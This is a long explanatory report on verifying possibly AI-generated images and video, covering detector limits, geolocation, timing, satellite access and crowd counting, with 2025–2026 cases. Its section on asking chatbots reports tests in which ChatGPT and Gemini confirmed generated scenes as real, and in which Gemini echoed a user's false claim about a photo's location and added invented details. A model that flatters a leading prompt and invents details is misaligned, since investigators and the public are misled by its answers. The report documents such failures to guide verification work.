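Early deepfakes mostly swapped faces, so developers trained their software to notice unnatural skin, odd blinking or lips that didn't match the speech. Those signs don't help with footage of floodwater or a burning port. The same problem came up weeks later with a video of an explosion on Borhan Street in Tehran. That clip was also a recording of a monitor playing security footage, so it had already lost much of the fine detail.

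Infrastructure operators face the same problem, and they may have to act before an expert can examine an image. After an earthquake in north-west England in 2025, Network Rail stopped trains because it had received a photograph of a collapsed bridge. The disruption affected 32 services before anyone established that the photograph was AI-generated. Sending someone to look at the bridge would be a more reliable check than running a detector.

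Many of the tools that failed on RA-Bench were built for general scenes, so training on faces can't fully explain the failures. Liu and colleagues found that a video's subject still affected how well detectors based on multimodal models performed. Skyra's recall was 12.6 percentage points lower on fakes showing war, crime, accidents, disasters or security camera footage than on other fakes. The researchers think this is because genuine footage of such events is also chaotic and low-quality.

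According to anlen and Wojciak, Sarah Barrington and Hany Farid found that even good forensic systems struggled with explosion videos, but that adding a physics model and classifiers trained only on explosions could greatly improve the results. However, developers would need different tools for floods, fires, crowds and satellite images, and could hardly build one for every kind of disaster.

### Small edits to genuine footage

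If someone replaces only the writing on a protester's sign, nearly all of the picture is still a real photograph, so a detector that scores the whole picture may find mostly genuine camera traces and classify it as real. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe two such cases from WITNESS's service, one involving Nigerian officials at a conference in Tokyo and the other Ukrainian children holding signs linked to the Azov military unit. The experts found these small changes exceptionally difficult to detect.

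Edited video causes similar trouble. The test by Liu and colleagues included real videos that software had relit or extended with new scenes. WaveRep performed worst on the extended videos and next worst on the relit ones. A detector that marks the suspicious area is more useful for such videos than one that gives a single score, because an examiner can look at that area and compare it with other footage.

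Harmless edits can lead a detector to flag genuine video as AI-generated. In Georgia, a video presented as evidence against protesters contained blurred areas and a red circle marking part of the scene. A detector flagged it as AI, but WITNESS's experts recognised the blurring and the circle as ordinary editing. A court that saw only the score might have thrown out genuine evidence, or accepted an accusation of forgery against whoever had added the circle.

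### Choosing a tool

WITNESS drew up a set of criteria for detection tools, called TRIED, from more than 40 real cases and from interviews with fact-checkers and forensic experts. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases its service analysed produced no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality and unrepresentative training data. WITNESS (2025) published the full checklist for developers, but a newsroom or court can turn its six criteria into questions to ask before using a tool:

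| Criterion | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Performance in real conditions | How often does the tool make mistakes on compressed reposts, noisy sound and scenes like the one in dispute? |
| Transparency | What kinds of media did the developer train it on? What can't it analyse? Does it show which areas or moments it found suspicious? |
| Accessibility | Can the people who need it afford it and use it without programming skills or a fast connection? Who keeps the files they upload? |
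| Fairness | Does it work equally well across skin tones, languages and accents? |
| Durability | When did the developer last update it, and what happens when maintenance stops? |
| Fit with other checks | Does it present its result as one piece of evidence and help the user to check it by other means? |

*TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak) describes cases where detection went wrong. Detectors couldn't reach a conclusion about a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war because its sound frequencies differed from those in their training data. Dark skin and heavy compression hindered the analysis of a Ghanaian politician's video. In Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector labeled the original as manipulated.

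TRIED has no pass mark, and its criteria can conflict. For example, publishing exactly what a detector looks for helps forgers evade it, so anlen and Wojciak suggest disclosing only the general kinds of training data and manipulation the tool covers. That is reasonable for a public website, but a defendant facing prison has a stronger claim to the details, and a judge could let the defence's expert examine them in confidence.

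For an investigator with little time, the first criterion matters most, because a tool can be free, well explained and up to date but still useless on the clip in question. The investigator can test the tool on a few dozen real and synthetic videos of similar events, all sent through the same messaging app. This sample is large enough to reveal a tool that labels every video real, but far too small to measure a 1% false-positive rate.

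### What an examiner should disclose

In the report, an examiner should identify the exact file by its hash and state whether it was the original, a repost or a recording of a screen. The examiner should name every tool, with its version and the date of the test, and give every result, including those that conflict. An examiner who ran six detectors and reported only the one that found a fake would mislead a court. If the examiner asked a multimodal model, the report should also include the exact question and settings, since another wording might have produced the opposite verdict.

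The examiner's report should also explain what the score means. Fact-checkers told WITNESS that they often found confidence scores hard to interpret. A score of 90 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the video is fake, and even a known error rate doesn't give that probability without the other evidence in the case. The examiner should state the threshold, the false-positive rate and the recall on fakes, and whether those figures come from videos like the disputed one. If nobody has tested the tool on such videos, the examiner should disclose that.

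A person should check whatever the software flagged and consider innocent explanations such as a caption, a blurred face or a sharpening filter. This isn't always possible. Some of WITNESS's experts chose not to watch one extremely graphic video and relied on the tools alone, which in that case agreed. A report should say when experts relied on the tools alone, because nobody could then have noticed a false alarm.

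Examiners need to be particularly careful when they find no signs of manipulation. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake. WITNESS's experts confirmed that it was authentic but struggled to supply evidence, because the absence of manipulation is harder to prove than its presence. An examiner using a tool like WaveRep might honestly report, "The detector did not flag this video. At this setting it wrongly flags about 1% of genuine reposted videos and misses about 86% of fakes." A reader would then understand that the result is weak evidence that the speech took place, and would look for other recordings of it or for people who were there.

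## Checking an incident against place, time and other records

At 11:23 p.m. on 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. A photograph then appeared on social media that seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks and bridges, learned of it at 12:30 a.m. and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025). Engineers inspected the bridge and found it intact. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight trains. Two weeks later, *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, still described the use of AI as suspected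 and the picture's exact origin as unverified.

Stopping the trains made sense even if the picture was probably fake. Suppose closing the line for 90 minutes costs £50,000 and a train running onto a collapsed bridge would cost £100 million, including the deaths (both figures are invented). The expected loss from keeping the trains running is the chance of a collapse multiplied by £100 million, which exceeds £50,000 once the chance is above one in 2,000. A controller who is 99.9% sure the picture is fake should still stop the trains, because the remaining one-in-a-thousand chance carries an expected loss of £100,000.

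A forger therefore only has to leave the controller slightly unsure whether something very dangerous has happened. Ignoring such pictures would be risky because one may eventually be real, but checking them faster reduces the cost of each fake. If a camera at the bridge could rule out a collapse in five minutes, the same hoax would cost about £2,800. In *Railways*, the UK rail minister, Hendy (2025), told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Its teams slow or stop trains and send staff to look, while colleagues consult drivers, security cameras and sensors on the structure.

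### Earlier copies and first uploaders

Most investigators can't send an engineer to the scene. They usually begin by running still frames from a video through a reverse image search, which can show within minutes that the video is older than the event it supposedly shows. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear site at Fordo in June 2025, Eurovision News Spotlight's *U.S. strikes on Iranian nuclear sites* traced one supposed video of the attack to a December 2024 news report, which had described it as showing Israeli strikes near Tartous, Syria.

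The date of a video's first upload can be enough to rule it out as footage of a later event. On 9 August 2026 an X account posted a video and presented it as Iran bombing Ben Gurion Airport, near Tel Aviv. Annie Lab's *Dated AI video used to falsely claim Iran struck Israeli airport* (2026) found signs of AI in the video and no verified report of such a strike. A missile-related incident did occur at the airport later, and someone who saw the video after that might have thought the news confirmed it, but the video was posted too early to show that incident.

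A search that finds no older copy of a video is much less informative, because a newly generated video has none. Investigators also have to check each clip in a compilation separately. PolitiFact's *These videos don’t show US strikes in Iran* describes a set of four clips that people shared in March 2026 as footage of new attacks on Iranian bases. Three showed signs of AI, and the fourth was real but dated from June 2025.

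An earlier copy can also expose an edit, even one published by a government. In January 2026 the official White House account posted a realistic picture of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong crying after her arrest. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account had already posted the original, in which Levy Armstrong was not crying. Both pictures show the same moment, and cropping or compression couldn't have added the tears.

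The order of posting doesn't prove by itself which version is the original, since a forger can publish first. In this case White House officials didn't defend the tears as real, and one wrote that the "memes will continue". The comparison was possible only because a cabinet member had published the unedited photograph. If the government had released only the altered one, a checker would have needed a witness to the arrest or another photographer's picture.

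The fake video of the strike on Tehran's Evin prison, which the Israeli foreign minister shared on 23 June 2025, was harder to trace. Its maker had apparently animated an old photograph, so there was no older video to find. DW's *Viral Evin prison blast video is likely AI fake* (2025) found a picture of the prison gate from January 2023 that matched the video down to the missing tiles beside the entrance. Turning the picture black and white made it look like security footage and made the source harder to find with a reverse image search. The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used the clip before removing it.

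Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital threats, looked into who had posted it first. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, traced it to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts, which had posted at the same hours and shared identical strings of hashtags. They compared the network's posts with Human Rights Watch's timing of the strikes:

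| Tehran time, 23 June 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | An account in the network mentions an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | Another account in the network posts the fake video |
| 12:06 | Someone outside the network posts the earliest apparently genuine video the researchers found |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

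Fittarelli and colleagues conclude that the network had prepared the operation in advance, and they assess that an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with it was most likely responsible. The fake was posted 48 minutes after the first strike, and animating a photograph can take only a few minutes, so its timing doesn't prove advance knowledge. A second, professionally edited video that appeared within an hour of the last strike is better evidence of preparation.

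Tracing an uploader has other limits. The earliest post an investigator can find may not be the first, since people delete posts and share videos in private chats. A dishonest uploader may also post something true, as when the network's 11:52 message correctly reported an explosion at the prison.

### Working out the place

Geolocation means working out where a camera stood from what the picture shows. The investigator uses fixed features, such as hills, road junctions and towers, and any writing on signs to narrow the search to a town. Satellite images and street-level photographs then help find the exact spot. If a chimney stands directly in front of a church spire in the picture, the camera must have been on the line that runs through both on a map. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross.

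Eurovision News Spotlight used this kind of comparison to locate another video said to show Fordo. Two pylons in the picture matched those at the Shahran oil depot in Tehran, which Israel had bombed earlier that month, so the footage was real but showed a different attack.

The method works poorly for an open field, a windowless room or a town with no street-level photographs. War also makes it harder, because the buildings in a video may be gone by the time an investigator looks for them.

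It also used to offer some protection against forgery, since few forgers could build a convincing copy of a real street. Three WITNESS staff members, writing for the Reuters Institute in *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, explain that video generators still struggle to recreate a real place accurately enough to survive close scrutiny, though they expect this to change. A forger can already get round the problem by giving the generator a real photograph to start from. According to an ABC News check archived by Airwars, the Evin fake was harder to verify because it showed the right gate, which anyone could find on Google Street View.

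### Working out the time

Chronolocation means working out when someone took a picture, and the sun's position is often the best evidence. On level ground, the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon is an object's height divided by the length of its shadow, so if a four-metre pole casts a four-metre shadow, the sun is at 45 degrees. Once the investigator knows the place and date, software can list the times when the sun stood at that angle.

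Two such times normally occur each day, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which is right. A 10% error in the shadow's length shifts the angle by about three degrees, which would change the estimated time by roughly a quarter of an hour on a spring morning in Tehran. The error would be larger around noon, when the sun's height hardly changes, so the investigator has to rely on the shadow's direction instead.

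Shadows are less useful for finding the date. The sun follows nearly the same path on 21 April as on 22 August, so an investigator needs something else to tell the two dates apart, such as crops, roadworks, advertisements or the weather. A wet street on a day when the nearest weather station recorded no rain is a reason for doubt, though a local shower may have missed the station. Matching weather doesn't prove that the footage is real, because a careful forger can look up the weather too.

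Bare shrubs by the prison gate helped expose the Evin video as a fake, because the strike took place in June. DW compared the shrubs with summer pictures of the prison and news photographs of the actual damage, all of which showed leaves. The maker of the fake had started from a winter photograph. Time and place together ruled out another clip from the same war, which people shared as footage of the American raid on Fordo. DW pointed out that the raid took place at night in the mountains, while the clip showed a grassy field in daylight.

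A clock printed in the corner of a video is much weaker evidence of the time of filming than a shadow. Anyone can add a clock with ordinary editing software, and a real security camera may have been set to the wrong time.

### Other cameras and outside records

A scene recorded from two positions is harder to fake because objects have to line up correctly in both views. On 1 March 2026 the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran, and an X user declared the pictures AI-generated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) found that a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had photographed the same scene seconds later from a different position. Both men worked for the same photo agency, so an investigator would still want a picture from someone outside the agency. Generators may also learn to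 produce matching views of an invented scene, so it is important to know who took each picture.

The investigator can also look for records that a forger doesn't control. The best ones, such as seismometer readings, were made automatically for another purpose before anyone knew there would be a dispute. EMSC, a European centre that collects earthquake data, lists readings of the Lancashire tremor from British and American agencies, so nobody could seriously have claimed that the earthquake was invented. But those readings can't show whether a bridge lost a wall.

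Seismic data can also reveal a large explosion, although distant stations may not detect a single missile hitting a building. Hospital records can show how many people arrived with blast injuries, and when. They omit people who died at the scene, and investigators need permission to see the records. The records are less independent when the government that released a video also runs the hospital.

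According to Fittarelli and colleagues, Human Rights Watch worked out when the Evin strikes happened from satellite images, satellite readings of unusual heat, informed sources, and the first reports and videos online. Each could have been wrong, but a single forger would have struggled to alter all of them.

Many other records exist only as web pages, which a forger can imitate. Schellmann and colleagues warn that AI can give a fake site's web address a plausible history. An investigator who finds a hospital's casualty list on an unfamiliar site should look for older copies in an independent web archive, then call the hospital using a number from another source, such as a directory published before the event.

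A forger can also invent a reason why a page is missing. The network that spread the Evin video posted a screenshot of a supposed BBC Persian article claiming that senior officials were fleeing Iran, with a caption saying that the BBC had deleted it within five minutes. A reader who searched for the article and found nothing might have taken that as confirmation. Archives often miss pages that were online so briefly, so they can't fully rule out such a story. The quickest check is to ask the BBC.

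### When satellite images are withheld

Satellite images are among the most useful outside records in a war because they show places that reporters can't reach. On 28 February 2026, a missile killed about 175 people, most of them children, at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how news organisations used satellite images and videos to investigate who fired it. News reports later said that an American military investigation had found the United States responsible.

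Many of those images came from Planet Labs, a Californian company whose satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how the company then cut off the supply. On 6 March, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to 14 days and expanded the area to include all of Iran. On 4 April, it told customers that the US government had asked every satellite company to withhold images of the region indefinitely, and it cut off public access to images taken since early March.

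Planet said the aim was to prevent enemies from using its images to attack American and allied forces and civilians. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, accepted that concern but told CJR that a two-week delay would have been enough. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick said the loss of images was worst in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still disputing what happened. Even a two-week delay would make images unavailable for that whole period.

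Reporters found partial substitutes. Data from the European Union's Copernicus satellites is free, but each pixel in the sharpest ordinary images from its Sentinel-2 satellites covers ten metres of ground, so a hole in a roof may not be visible. Bellingcat, an investigative group, used Copernicus radar data to map damage. Others bought pictures from the European company Airbus.

The Washington Post even used satellite pictures published by Iran, one of the warring governments. Iran said they showed more than 100 successful strikes on sites used by American forces and their partners. The reporters laid the pictures over the last sharp Planet images and blurrier ones from Copernicus to see whether the buildings and damage matched. The Iranian pictures appeared genuine, and the newspaper counted 217 damaged structures and 11 damaged pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. Iran had chosen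 which pictures to release, so they were better evidence of its hits than of its misses. The reporters found ten further damaged structures in older Planet images.

Companies may later release satellite images they withheld. In July Planet restored access to about 250,000 pictures taken since 9 March, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). Those pictures can help a court or a historian, but they came too late for a newspaper deciding in April what to print. The restored access didn't last everywhere. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relays a New York Times report of new pressure from Washington in November. On 2 December the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported in *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) that commercial companies were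 again restricting images of the Middle East. An investigator who finds no satellite picture of a strike this month can't treat that as evidence that nothing happened.

### The Borhan Street video

On 15 June 2025, Israeli missiles struck the Tajrish area of northern Tehran. Iranian state media released a video that appeared to show the attack on Borhan Street. It was filmed from a monitor playing security footage. Ynet's *Cars in Quds Square flew into the air* describes an explosion in a building, followed seconds later by a blast that throws several cars into the air. Reports put the death toll at 18.

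Nobody seriously disputed that the strike had happened. Investigators matched the buildings in the video to the street and compared the video with other verified footage, and one investigator worked out the coordinates of both explosions. This was a very good result by the usual standards of geolocation.

Experts still disagreed about the video itself. Alimardani and Gregory (2025) report in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that some tools used by WITNESS's rapid response service found evidence of generative AI. The service's experts noticed blurring around parts of the picture, which might mean someone had painted over them. They also thought the blast affected the motorcycles and the people crossing the road unnaturally. BBC Verify and Hany Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. Either side could be right, because a recording of a screen preserves little forensic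 detail.

Even the release date is uncertain. Alimardani and Gregory say the clip circulated on 15 June, the day of the strike. But The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) reported on 4 July that state television had broadcast it the day before, and Ynet also treated it as newly released more than a week after the war. The later date seems more likely, since two outlets covered the release as news at the time. If that is right, anyone who wanted to alter the video had more than two weeks to do it.

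Geolocation couldn't settle the disagreement, because an untouched recording, an altered one and a fake made from a photograph of the street would all show the right place. A matching location is therefore weak evidence that the footage is genuine. It is more useful for verifying the event, because investigators then know exactly where to look for damage and which residents to ask. If satellite images and witnesses confirm a strike at that spot, the claim that it happened no longer depends on the video. A mismatch is more decisive, as with the grassy field presented as Fordo.

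A fake video of a real event can still mislead people about what happened. The Evin fake showed a neat explosion that destroyed the prison gate. Alimardani and Gregory describe the actual attack as far less precise, with deaths among prisoners, visiting relatives and people who lived nearby. Iranian authorities said that it killed 80 people. A viewer who accepted the clip because they knew Israel had bombed Evin would have got a false idea of how the attack was carried out.

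The disputed details of the Borhan Street video could matter in court, since Iran presented it as proof of a war crime. An inquiry could establish the strike and the deaths from other evidence. It should be more careful about using the video to count the people on the street or to determine the cause of the second blast, which Ynet described as unclear. The original file from the camera system, or footage from another camera on the street, would best resolve the doubt.

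### Asking a chatbot where and when

General-purpose chatbots can suggest a location in seconds, which makes them tempting in a busy newsroom. In the Reuters Institute article, the WITNESS staff members tested several with images they had generated or altered. Newer models may do better than the ones tested, which the article identifies by product but not by version. It dates only one test, to 11 October 2025.

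One test used a grainy night scene made with the video generator Runway and labelled as security footage from the Gaza border. ChatGPT suggested coordinates at two real crossings, Erez and Kerem Shalom, without recognising that the scene was artificial. Another test used a generated picture of Times Square in New York, which both ChatGPT and Gemini confirmed as genuine, citing landmarks such as the Coca-Cola billboard. Both chatbots identified the location correctly, but recognisable landmarks don't prove that a picture is a real photograph.

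Gemini made a similar mistake about time. The testers started with a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025. They used an image editor to restore the building and added a timestamp of 10:45 a.m. on 15 October 2025. They asked Gemini when the picture was taken, and it found that the shadows and street activity fitted the timestamp. It mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the picture showed the building's current condition.

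In the test on 11 October, the testers added a label to a real news photograph of an explosion, placing it in Gaza the previous day. None of the models flagged the date as doubtful, although a ceasefire had reportedly just been agreed. The models' answers were more accurate in later tests, so two investigators who ask the same question a few weeks apart may get different results.

The wording of a question could also change the answer. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the testers asked neutrally. When they said they had read that the photograph showed the Los Angeles fires, its answer repeated the false claim and added invented details. An investigator who already suspects a place can easily get false confirmation this way.

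These were a few chosen examples, so they show what kinds of mistake to expect but not how often chatbots make them. A chatbot can still suggest leads. An investigator might ask which towns have a clock tower like the one in a video, without mentioning the place named in the caption, and then compare the tower and the streets around it with a map. If the footage could endanger someone, describing the tower in words is safer than uploading the picture.

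## Estimating the size of a crowd

Once an investigator has established where and when a crowd gathered, the next dispute is often about its size. Nobody can count everyone in a packed square, so the figure is an estimate, and people argued over such estimates long before AI could generate images of a march.

### Area times density

The usual method goes back to Herbert Jacobs, who taught journalism at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1960s. His office overlooked a plaza where students protested against the Vietnam War, and its paving formed a grid. He counted the students in a few squares, took the average, and multiplied it by the number of squares the crowd covered. His rules of thumb are still in use. Each person takes up about ten square feet in a loose crowd (roughly 1 person per square metre), four and a half in a dense one (2.4 per square metre), and two and a half in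 a tightly packed one (4.3 per square metre).

Most crowds are tight near the stage and thin at the edges, so an investigator divides the ground into zones. Suppose a rally fills a city square like this:

| Zone | Area (square metres) | People per square metre | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the stage | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Edges | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Total | 12,000 | | 24,000 |

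The areas come from a map and are fairly reliable, but the densities are judgements. If the true densities could all be 25% lower or higher, the crowd numbered between 18,000 and 30,000. If the errors in the three zones were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the range would shrink to about 20,000 to 28,000. But one person judging all three zones from one photograph will probably err in the same direction each time.

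The map also gives an upper limit on the crowd's size, even if no photograph of the crowd exists. Fitting 100,000 people into these 12,000 square metres would require more than eight people per square metre, a density at which people get crushed. An investigator can reject that figure unless the crowd spilled into the side streets.

### Angle, moment and turnover

In a photo taken at head height, the front rows hide the gaps behind them, so a thin crowd can look solid. A long lens exaggerates this because it makes distant people look close together. Pictures from directly above show the gaps, although trees, banners and umbrellas hide some of the people.

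The timing of a photograph also affects how large a crowd looks. A square may be half empty an hour before the main speech and full during it, so a supporter and an opponent can each publish an unaltered photograph and leave opposite impressions of the turnout.

Even a photograph that shows everyone present misses people who have left or not yet arrived. If a square holds 24,000 people at any given time over six hours and each person stays for two hours, then 24,000 is the correct figure for peak attendance and 72,000 is the correct figure for total attendance.

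Marchers are easier to count as they pass a fixed line. If 200 pass every minute for two hours, the count is 24,000. This misses people who join after that line, so Paul Yip of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues used two lines and a survey. Suppose 20,000 people pass the first line and 16,000 pass the second, and three quarters of those surveyed at the second line say they also passed the first. Then 12,000 were counted twice, and the total is 20,000 + 16,000 − 12,000 = 24,000.

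### What automated counting adds

People train a typical automated counter by marking every head with a dot in a large set of crowd photographs. A neural network learns from these to predict how many heads each small patch of a picture contains, and the software adds up the patches to get the count. This works even where bodies overlap too much for software to pick out individuals. The software can also process hours of video, which helps when people come and go during an event. But it can't count people hidden behind a banner, and it may do badly on scenes unlike its training pictures. It will also count the people in a generated image, so an investigator has to authenticate the picture first.

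Researchers including Yip tried this on Hong Kong's pro-democracy march of 1 July 2019, as the New York Times reported. They fixed seven iPads to two footbridges on the route, combined the software's results with counts by hand, and estimated that there were 265,000 marchers. The organisers had announced 550,000, and the police 190,000. The police figure was for the busiest moment, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the researchers' total, but the organisers' figure is harder to reconcile with it.

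### Why police and organisers disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Police often want to know the peak size, because it determines how many officers they need, while organisers want to include everyone who came. The two may also draw the crowd's boundary differently or disagree about whether to count onlookers. Both also have an interest in the answer, because turnout suggests how much public support the organisers have and whether a government can ignore them.

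Estimates of a crowd's size can differ widely even without digital forgery, as they did for the Million Man March in Washington in October 1995. The National Park Service estimated 400,000 people, while the organisers claimed at least 1.5 million. Researchers at Boston University analysed aerial photographs and estimated about 837,000, give or take 20%. That range, from about 670,000 to about a million, was well above the official count and well below the organisers' claim. The organisers had threatened to sue, and in 1996 Congress told the Park Service to stop spending money on counting crowds in the capital. That ended the arguments over the official number but left reporters to choose between claims from interested parties.

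### The fake marches of 2026

Synthetic media can show a march that never took place, and fact-checkers in Britain repeatedly found such videos from September to November 2026. On 23 September, Full Fact's *AI-generated video of people marching in London shared online* (2026) examined a Facebook video that claimed to show "thousands" marching through central London. In the video, a police officer merges into a marcher. Two days later, Full Fact's *AI-generated video of Manchester protest shared on social media* (2026) examined a clip captioned "Do you stand with this massive crowd?" Both contained Google's SynthID watermark, as did a video of a supposed march for Palestine that month. In late November, Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) covered a clip in which a man says, "Just look at the size of this crowd," and claims that the mainstream media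 won't show it.

Fake crowd clips mainly convey the size of the crowd, and often leave its cause vague. Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper, reports that Lead Stories found a pattern in several British fakes of prominent flags, TV-style graphics, general complaints about the state of the country, and appeals to like and share. It also describes a fake crowd outside Parliament that Full Fact exposed partly because Westminster Bridge was in the wrong place.

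Similar videos were circulating on TikTok across Europe. Euronews' fact-checking team published *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) on 24 September, and *KI-Videos auf TikTok* (Wannenmacher, 2026) summarises the team's findings. The videos had appeared over the previous four months and were presented as footage of protests in Germany, France, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and Britain, but none of the protests had happened. Some clips had more than 300,000 views, and many commenters thought they were real.

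In the Portuguese example, a phone call and a map were enough to show that the video was fake, without a detector. The reporter holds a microphone with the logo of the public broadcaster RTP, but when Euronews called RTP, it said that she didn't work there and that it had nothing to do with the video. The clip also has a building where the map shows the river Tagus.

Nobody has established who made the TikTok videos. Several of the German ones carried slogans supporting the far-right party AfD, but Wannenmacher stresses that Euronews gave no evidence that a party was behind them. Money is a plausible motive, because it explained an earlier wave of protest videos. Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (January 2026) identified 550 accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-made protest videos about 18 countries, with over 89 million views. A person who ran several of these accounts said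 the aim was either to sell the account or to reach 10,000 followers, after which TikTok would pay perhaps $1,000 to $1,500 a month. The cause hardly mattered, since one account backed both candidates in Chile's 2025 presidential election within hours.

Similar businesses operate on Facebook. In November 2025, ISD's *Hate for profit* described a network run from Sri Lanka that posted anti-migrant material about Britain, much of it AI-made, apparently just for profit. The network's 128 pages and groups had more than 1.6 million followers. In September 2026, Summers's *AI-generated protesters passed off as real Australians* described spam accounts doing the same with AI-generated images of angry Australians, some of which showed cars parked on the wrong side of the road. Neither investigation links its accounts to the British or European march videos, so it is still a guess that those videos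 were made for profit.

Some operations aim to get people onto the streets. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) reports more than 26.3 million likes, comments and other engagements across one network, although many of the network's videos had nothing to do with protests. A fake crowd in such videos could help draw a real one, and investigators would then have to tell footage of the two apart.

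### Gosport

On 25 October 2026, people marched against immigration in Gosport, a town on England's south coast. On 8 November, a Facebook account called UK Today posted a video under the headline "Hundreds gather for migration protest in Gosport". Lead Stories found that the video was AI-generated. SynthID and the commercial detector Hive both flagged it, a Tesco shop in it had a second sign reading "Teso", and the soundtrack contained more clapping than the visible protesters could have produced.

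The account acknowledged in the last lines of its caption that the reel was AI-generated, "for creative and illustrative purposes", and didn't depict a verified real protest. Anyone who read only the headline would have missed this, and even someone who read to the end might have wrongly concluded that nobody had marched in Gosport. TikTok's labels on the European videos have the same problem. Wannenmacher points out that an "AI" label doesn't tell viewers whether the protest took place.

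The local newspaper's report of the October march also put the turnout in the hundreds, so the fake's headline was about right. But the people in the video are not evidence for that number. A better estimate has to start with photographs taken in Gosport on 25 October.

### Real crowds made bigger or smaller

The easiest way to exaggerate support is to reuse images of a crowd from another event. Before Germany's election in February 2025, TikTok videos claimed to show hundreds of thousands of people marching for the AfD. Euronews (2025) found that many of them were genuine footage of other events, including protests against the party. In October 2026, an X user presented a February 2025 rally marking the anniversary of a deadly train crash in Greece as a new Greek protest. Lead Stories noted that there had been protests in Greece that day, but they were against a visit by the US secretary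 of state. Searching for earlier copies can expose this kind of reuse.

A large rally can also be used to exaggerate the size of smaller ones. Jones (2025) reported that after up to 150,000 people attended a far-right demonstration in London in September 2025, a series of posts used misleading images to claim that similar protests were spreading across Europe.

Editing can also change the apparent size of a real crowd. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, a government photographer cropped empty ground out of official pictures, at the new administration's request, so that the crowd looked larger. An AI tool can fill the empty ground with people, or replace people with paving. In the worked example, adding 1,000 square metres of crowd at four people per square metre would raise the estimate from 24,000 to 28,000. The new total wouldn't look suspicious, because it is still within the original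 range of 18,000 to 30,000. To detect the edit, the investigator would have to notice that another camera showed bare ground in the same place at the same time.

### The Detroit rally

On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential candidate, held a rally at a hangar at Detroit's main airport. Her campaign put the crowd at about 15,000. Four days later Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that nobody had been waiting at her plane and that she had "A.I.'d" the crowd in a photograph. He cited the fact that the aircraft did not reflect the crowd, which is weak evidence because what a curved, shiny surface reflects depends on where the camera is.

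The claim was false. Television channels had broadcast the rally live, news agency photographers had taken pictures from several positions, and people in the crowd had posted their own videos. These recordings showed the same plane and packed tarmac. Hany Farid also analysed the disputed photograph, which a campaign worker had taken, and found no sign that AI had generated or altered it. His analysis helped, but the other recordings would have been enough without it, because Harris's campaign did not control the broadcasters or the thousands of phones in the crowd.

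This footage disproved the claim that nobody was there, but it didn't establish that the crowd numbered 15,000. That figure came from an interested party, and checking it would require the area of the hangar and tarmac and an estimate of the crowd's density.

False accusations of fakery sometimes come from people other than those they help. In September 2026, a photograph of a German motorway bridge hung with AfD flags spread online, and within hours people were calling it an AI image or a montage from 2025. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Weidel-Foto von der A20*, found that the photograph was real and that a video documented the event.

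### Counting without relying on one image

The Detroit recordings worked as a check because they overlapped. With two overlapping views, an investigator can mark the edge of the crowd on a map from each, and use the second to see areas that are blocked in the first.

Overhead photographs are best for estimating crowd density, provided it is known when they were taken. Reuters published pictures of the 2009 and 2017 presidential inaugurations taken from the top of the Washington Monument at about the same time of day. Comparing a picture from noon with one from two hours earlier would have meant little. Satellites rarely pass over at the right moment, so most overhead pictures come from drones, helicopters and tall buildings.

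Transport records don't depend on pictures. By 11 a.m. on the day of the 2017 inauguration, Washington's metro had recorded 193,000 trips, against 513,000 by the same hour on the day of the 2009 inauguration. Not every passenger was going to the ceremony and many spectators came on foot, so these figures are better for comparing two events than for counting either. They also work poorly for small crowds. Gosport has no railway station, and a few hundred extra passengers on its buses and its ferry to Portsmouth might not stand out from ordinary Sunday traffic.

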